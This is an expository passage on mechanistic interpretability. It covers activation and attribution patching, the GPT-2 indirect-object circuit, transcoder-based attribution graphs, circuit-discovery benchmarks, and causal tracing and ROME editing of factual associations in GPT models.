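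Path expansion stops at an MLP layer because the layer contains a nonlinear function, and freezing attention does not help. The paths on either side of that function are still linear. *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes this as splitting the OV circuit in two. With matrices acting on column vectors, $W_{\text{in}} W_{OV} W_E$ shows how each attended token drives each neuron, and $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ shows how each neuron affects the logits. The author applied this to a one-layer model trained to add two numbers. The input to many neurons varied periodically with the number, which suggested an algorithm based on trigonometric functions. Further checks confirmed that this was at least part of what the model did.

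That approach needs neurons with a recognizable meaning, but language models have few. Elhage and colleagues made progress mainly with neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a summary of follow-up work from February 2023, they cite evidence from Black and colleagues that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

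Later researchers tried to get around this in different ways. Dar, Geva and colleagues, whose work Loftus and colleagues summarize, multiplied every kind of weight matrix, including those in the MLPs, by the embedding matrix to read its contents as lists of words. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sentiment of film reviews, the changes in its weights translated into words that describe feelings about films. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used learned features instead of neurons as the unit of analysis. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

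Attention heads may need similar treatment. To study how heads share work, Anthropic built a toy problem with five separate attention patterns and a model with only two heads to represent them. If heads in full-sized models also share work this way, a single head can take part in several unrelated behaviours, and a single behaviour can be spread over several heads.

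## Ways of crediting a behaviour to a component

MLP layers prevent researchers from working out a whole circuit from the weights alone, so work on full-sized language models relies mostly on experiments. A researcher runs the model, changes the output of one component and measures how the answer changes. Different versions of this experiment can give different results for the same component without any being wrong, because they measure different things.

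All of these methods need a number that represents the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". A component that raises the logits of all cities equally leaves this difference unchanged, so the measure separates the choice of city from the prediction that a city comes next. Logit differences also add up across components, unlike probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, if the model initially favours the wrong answer strongly, any change that damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

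### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest test requires no intervention. The final logits are a sum over components, so one can compute each component's term. If a component writes the vector $c$ at the last position, and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{Rome}}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two answers, its direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$\frac{(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

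where $\sigma$ is the final normalization factor, fixed at its value from that run. In the "tick tock" model, which had no normalization, the head added 1.5 to "tick" and 0.5 to "tock", so its direct contribution to the difference was 1.

One run of the model gives this number for every component. It measures what a component writes directly to the output and misses any effect the component has through others. In the "James Bond" example, the vector that the previous-token head writes at "Bond" never reaches the last position directly, so direct logit attribution gives the head no credit, even though the induction circuit can't work without it.

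### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model still behaves the same way without the component. The result depends on what the researcher substitutes for the component's output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts, which removes only the information that varies across those texts. For example, if every reference text has a name at a certain position, the average still carries the information that a name is there, but not which name.

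Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its actual output on a different prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) justifies this choice with an argument from Chan and colleagues that replacing the output with zeros or an average can push the model into states that no real text would produce.

### Patching in two directions

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching. The researcher picks a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupt prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in". Noising copies a component's output from the corrupt run into the clean run, which shows whether the clean output was necessary for the right answer. Denoising copies the component's output from the clean run into the corrupt run, which shows whether the clean output is sufficient to restore the right answer.

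Researchers usually put the result on a scale set by the two unpatched runs. If $m$ is the logit difference, the effect of denoising is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to whole circuits. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. If the clean difference is 4, the corrupt difference is −4 and the patched difference is 2, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. For noising, the numerator becomes $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}$, the amount lost.

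The choice of corrupt prompt determines which components the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language. Neither prompt would reveal a component that responds only to the sentence being about a location, since its output is the same in the clean and corrupt runs. Causal tracing, the form of denoising used in the best-known work on facts, adds random noise to the embeddings of the original prompt instead of using a second prompt.

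### When the two directions disagree

Suppose that two components, A and B, output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt prompt. A later component combines their outputs $a$ and $b$ into a logit difference $m$ in one of three ways:

- OR: $m = 4\min(a+b,\,1)$, so either one is enough.
- AND: $m = 4\max(a+b-1,\,0)$, so the model needs both.
- Sum: $m = 2a + 2b$.

In every case the clean run gives 4 and the corrupt run gives 0. Now patch A alone.

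| Arrangement | Remove A from the clean run | Effect | Restore A in the corrupt run | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $m = 4$ | 0 | $m = 4$ | 1 |
| AND | $m = 0$ | 1 | $m = 0$ | 0 |
| Sum | $m = 2$ | 0.5 | $m = 2$ | 0.5 |

In the OR arrangement, a researcher who only ablates would conclude that A has nothing to do with the behaviour, and one who only restores would conclude that A accounts for all of it. In the AND arrangement, each would reach the other's conclusion. Both measurements are correct, but removing A shows what it contributes while B is working, and restoring A shows what it contributes while B is not. The two are equal only when the contributions of A and B add.

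Noising and denoising also disagree when components depend on one another in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupt. Restoring the neuron fully recovers the answer, since its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components. A component can therefore appear to store a fact that it only passes on.

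### Direct and indirect effects

In ordinary patching, every later component recomputes its output, so the measured change is the patched component's total effect. The direct effect is the part that reaches the model's output without passing through later components. Researchers measure it by holding those components at their values from before the patch. The indirect effect is the remainder.

A component's direct effect and its effect through later components can have opposite signs. McGrath and colleagues, whose results Heimersheim and Nanda summarize, found that when they removed a component, later ones made up for about 70 percent of its contribution. They called this the Hydra effect. If the component had added 1 to the logit difference, removing it directly lowers the difference by 1, later components raise it by 0.7, and the total drop is only 0.3.

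Path patching generalizes this separation to any connection. The researcher changes what component A sends to component C and leaves every other route from A unchanged. Unlike ordinary patching, this can show whether A affects C only through B, or affects C directly while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Studies define "direct" differently. Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it runs through MLP layers.

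The term "indirect effect" is also used in conflicting ways. In causal statistics, it means the influence of the prompt on the output that runs through a chosen component. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) and several benchmarks follow that usage, so their indirect effect is the whole patching effect described above.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component and each prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Let $a$ be a component's activation in one run, $a + \delta$ its activation in the other, and $M$ the logit difference as a function of that activation. The exact effect and the estimate are

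$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the slope at $a$ stays the same up to $a + \delta$. Attention can break this assumption badly. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 5 higher than the second's in the clean run but 5 lower in the corrupt run. The weight on the first token then falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.99. But the slope of the softmax at the clean scores is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change of −10 in the score difference gives an estimate of −0.07.

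Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading term of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{T} H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Adding this term in the example above improves the estimate to −0.39, which is still less than half the true change. They therefore split large patches into several steps and correct each step, which reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that most of the error arises in the layers after the component. Earlier fixes were based on the curvature of the component's own activation function, which is almost uncorrelated with the curvature that causes the error.

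Another common remedy is to average the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupt and clean inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) this way. The method scores the connections, or edges, between components, and a separate node version scores the components themselves. *RelP* (2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among its causes.

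In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's total error (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). The estimates for a given component also tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts for the same task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore measured the effects exactly on a few prompts and used the results to correct the estimates for the rest. This cut the error of the average effects on factual completions by 75 to 79 percent.

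### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used most of these tests in one study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

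The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits, with replacement activations from sentences that had three unrelated names, and identified a few heads in the last layers. Three of these, the name movers, attended to "Mary" and copied it. The researchers checked the copying separately by passing name tokens through each head's OV circuit. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

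Path patching into the queries of the name movers identified four heads that steer them towards "Mary" and away from "John". Path patching into the values of those four heads then identified the heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

| Head type | Position where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
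| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Produces the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Last token | Reads that signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last token | Attends to "Mary" and copies it |
| Negative name mover | Last token | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
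| Backup name mover | Last token | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The signal from the S-inhibition heads contains both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Surprisingly, the induction heads help the model avoid a name here instead of repeating one, so a head's usual function doesn't determine what it does in a particular task.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and found that only four of them had behaved much like name movers beforehand. They guessed that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing heads.

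This is close to the OR arrangement, and it distorts rankings as the toy example predicts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the two groups by noising, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. They then repeated the test with some of the later components pinned to their clean values, so that those components could not compensate. This time the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

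### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it by replacing activations with their averages over the three-name sentences. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ are intact, and $F(M)$ is that of the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the circuit.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference.
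- Completeness: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference to $F(C \setminus K)$.

The completeness criterion is needed because models can contain redundant mechanisms. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But removing that copy from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model still produces the behaviour.

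The circuit did well on minimality, since every head accounted for at least 1 percent of the original logit difference in some setting. It also did well on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole head types. But a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original difference, and the heads in those subsets were not obviously related. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the final circuit did, but failed the easier completeness tests. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

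Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers intact throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. They report that the circuit makes up 1.1 percent of the model's pairs, each made up of a head and a token position. The circuit is much less local when measured by heads alone, since it includes about 18 percent of the model's 144 heads.

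Their account led to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 percent, while the rate was 0.4 percent with a similar sentence about John.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The circuit study treats each head as a unit and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took on the MLPs by replacing them with transcoders. A transcoder learns to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, but with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer $\ell$ and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

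$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. When the transcoder replaced every MLP, the model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

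A replacement model that matches the original model's output only half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the exact difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

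With these parts frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and path expansion works again. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, through residual connections and OV circuits. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. For example, edges of 1.5 and 0.7 from two features and −0.2 from an error node would give an input of 2.0. An edge is therefore a direct effect with attention held fixed, and indirect effects correspond to longer paths.

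In one case, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote "DAG". Each path went through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. Such graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. Their default settings remove about 90 percent of the nodes and keep roughly 80 percent of the explained behaviour.

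The graph doesn't explain the corrections or the frozen attention patterns. The corrections become error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but because attention is frozen, it omits the induction step, the match between the two "Aunt"s. The 2021 analysis of two-layer models explained this step, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is a regression in this respect.

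Two scores measure how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient, giving partial credit for the share of important nodes' immediate inputs that do not come from error nodes. On an example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while transcoders trained one layer at a time scored 0.37 and 0.78. The completeness score can change little even when there is a serious problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a model's weights and kept using the transcoder trained before the change. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 but the completeness score fell by only 0.06, because the error nodes accounted for what the old features could no longer represent.

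Even a graph with few errors describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing features in both models. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

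It is also unclear how much transcoders improve on ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found them substantially better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from neurons, keeping only the strongest active, and found mixed results. At practical levels of sparsity, the publicly released Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for the image generator FLUX.

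### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods of finding circuits. Its tasks are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$ of them, replaces the rest with activations from a corrupt prompt, and computes the normalized effect $f(k)$. One summary measure, the circuit-model distance, is

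$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

so 0 is best. For a further test, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit. Here the score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
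|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

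EAP-IG did best overall. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 but did poorly elsewhere, which is odd because the attribution methods are approximations of it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests each edge alone, and the OR and AND cases show that single effects needn't predict what happens when many edges change together. But attribution patching has the same limitation, so that can't be the whole explanation. Nodes scored low partly because the benchmark counts all the outgoing edges of each node a circuit includes.

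Plain attribution patching is less dependable than these averages suggest. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits found with this method scored below 0.3 for faithfulness on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than a fully ablated model.

Later entries improved on the baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team combined the scores of several methods and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Both did well, but on many tasks EAP-IG already scored so close to zero that little improvement was possible. In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced a method that learns which sets of heads to patch together. Across five tasks and three models, it beat EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal damages the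 intended task but spares others, and it did at least as well as exact patching of single heads.

These rankings depend on the evaluation. The benchmark replaces activations on the excluded edges with activations from corrupt prompts, which favours methods that use the same replacement to find the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several kinds of ablation side by side because switching between them can reverse the order of the methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that when a study keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, the circuit can score well by using connections that the method never identified.

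Faithfulness can also favour the wrong circuit when all of this is held constant. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Among circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes matched the model's behaviour less well on held-out tests. In those cases the method had found the better circuit, but selecting by faithfulness would have discarded it.

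## Where language models keep facts, and whether that shows where to edit them

In 2022, researchers used activation patching to find where GPT models recall individual facts, then successfully rewrote facts by changing weights in that region. A year later, another group showed that such edits work about equally well whether or not activation patching identifies the edited layer. Both results have held up, and they are compatible because a fact can be "in" a layer in three different senses.

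### Carrying, storing and controlling a fact

Take the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and one MLP layer of a language model.

- The layer may carry the fact. As the model processes the prompt, the layer's output contains information that leads to the answer "Paris". Activation patching tests this.
- The layer may store the fact. Its weights link the tower to Paris, so it can supply "Paris" when its input only identifies the tower. Evidence for this has to concern the weights, for example whether the fact can still be recovered after someone changes them.
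- The layer may control the fact. Changing its weights changes the model's answer. Editing tests this.

Part of a language model can store a fact, carry it to where the model produces the answer, or change the answer when edited, and none of these implies the others. An attention head that copies "Paris" to the last position carries the fact but may not store it. An engineer could edit a late layer so that it pushes the answer towards "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, even if that layer never stored the original fact and the link to Paris remains elsewhere in the weights. A layer that does store the fact may be a poor place to edit if another layer has a copy.

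### MLP layers as memories

The idea that MLP layers store facts comes partly from the shape of their equation. If $k_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{in}}$ that belongs to neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the neuron's row of $W_{\text{out}}$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same formula as a key-value memory, an earlier design in which a network compares its input with a list of keys and returns a weighted sum of their values. The main difference is that the key-value memory applies a softmax to the weights.

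To see what such memories contain, they studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

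The evidence about values was weaker. Multiplying a value by the output embedding matrix shows which token it promotes most. In the upper layers, this token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example for up to 3.5 percent of the memories, compared with 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

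An MLP layer therefore isn't a table with one fact per row. The experiment was also about predicting the next word in ordinary text, not recalling facts about named things. But it gave later researchers a reason to look for facts in MLP layers, and its description of those layers is still used. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum and calls the layer a possible "knowledge retrieval module".

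### Tracing facts in GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing for facts. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", completed with "Seattle".

For each prompt, they ran the model in three ways. In the clean run, they recorded every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored a chosen vector to its clean value and let the model compute everything after it as usual. They repeated this with ten samples of noise.

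Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring parts of the clean computation recovered some of this loss.

| What they restored | Position | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
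| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

The new finding was a strong effect at the end of the subject's name. Restoring a single vector there, many layers before the answer appeared, reversed almost half of the noise's effect. The effect at the end of the prompt was also large, but this was expected because the model predicts its answer from that position.

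To test whether the MLP layers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at this position but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so their effect depended on the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made much less difference.

These results point to a band of layers rather than a single layer. Restoring one MLP output generally did almost nothing, so the experiment restored ten at a time. Some cases differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the token that mattered most was "Windows", not the last one. The noise also had to be strong, because at one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was too small to divide among components. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20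 billion), although early attention layers seemed to matter more in those models.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add properties the model has memorized about that subject. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold a given fact equally well.

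### Three stages of recall

Tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not how the model gets from the subject to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking information from moving between chosen positions. They set the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity over several adjacent layers, which made the attention weights zero, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

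Their account has three stages:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of its properties. For "Iron Man", the vector came to promote words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 most promoted tokens were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers removed ten early MLP layers at that position, this share fell by about 88 percent. Removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.
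2. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position. Blocking it lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent.
3. In middle to upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the subject's vector and pick out the requested property. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60 percent.

In the third stage, attention selects the answer from many candidates rather than just copying it. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted was only about 1,000. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers.

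Some attention heads also seem to store facts. Geva and colleagues multiplied the heads' OV matrices by the token embeddings, much as in the transformer circuits framework, and checked whether a subject's tokens mapped to the answer. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights contained this link. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. The method is approximate, because the heads receive enriched vectors rather than raw embeddings. Even so, the weights responsible for a fact may be in early MLP layers, in later attention heads, or in both.

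### Writing a fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis by writing false facts into the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer. This matrix, $W$, turns the column vector $k$, which holds the activations of all the layer's neurons, into the output $v = Wk$. Here the key is $k$, the whole pattern of activations, whereas in the 2020 account each neuron had its own key.

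Suppose the layer has learned many key-value pairs, collected as the columns of $K$ and $V$, and that $W$ fits them as well as possible in the least-squares sense. The derivative of the squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$ is then zero, which gives

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but must map a chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$:

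$$\text{minimize } \tfrac12 \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The standard method for such problems adds the constraint to the objective with a vector $\Lambda$ of unknown multipliers:

$$L = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

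Subtract the equation for the original $W$, and write $C$ for $KK^T$. The terms in $V$ cancel:

$$(\hat W - W)\, C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The last step assumes that $C$ has an inverse and uses the fact that it is symmetric. Substituting this $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

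The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The weight change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how an auditor can use this distinctive structure to identify the edited layer.

A small example shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, let $k_* = (1,1)$, and let the wanted output be $v_* = (3,1)$ instead of the current $(1,1)$. Suppose the old keys use the first coordinate much more than the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $\Lambda = (2,0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$, which gives

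$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, as required. The output for the key $(1,0)$ changes by 0.4, while the output for $(0,1)$ changes by 1.6. The formula makes most of the change in the direction that the old keys use least, which limits the damage to other memories. The real $K$ is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from activations on a sample of Wikipedia.

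ROME computes only the final weight change in closed form, using a key and a value that it has to find first. For the key, it averages the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over 50 prompts, each with a short random text before the subject. For the value, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a".

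ROME chooses the value $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the rest of the model produce the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the later layers can turn some vector at that site into the new answer, but not that the old answer came from the same site.

### How well the edits worked

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a lower probability than to the true ones. An edit should make the false answer more probable than the true one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. It should also leave similar subjects unchanged, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should not change where the model places other buildings in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL passed each test.

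| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins in paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed much the same. But each edit worked in only one direction, so a statement that begins with the Space Needle and one that begins with Seattle's landmark needed separate edits.

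Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to paraphrases when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, especially layer 18. This was close to the region that causal tracing had identified, and they took the agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### From tracing to editing, step by step

The argument for using a trace to choose where to edit runs roughly as follows:

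1. A layer's tracing effect shows how much information about the fact its output carries.
2. A layer whose output carries the fact at the subject's last token stores it in its weights.
3. An edit works best at the weights that store the fact it is meant to replace.
4. For any given fact, then, the layer with the largest tracing effect is the best one to edit.

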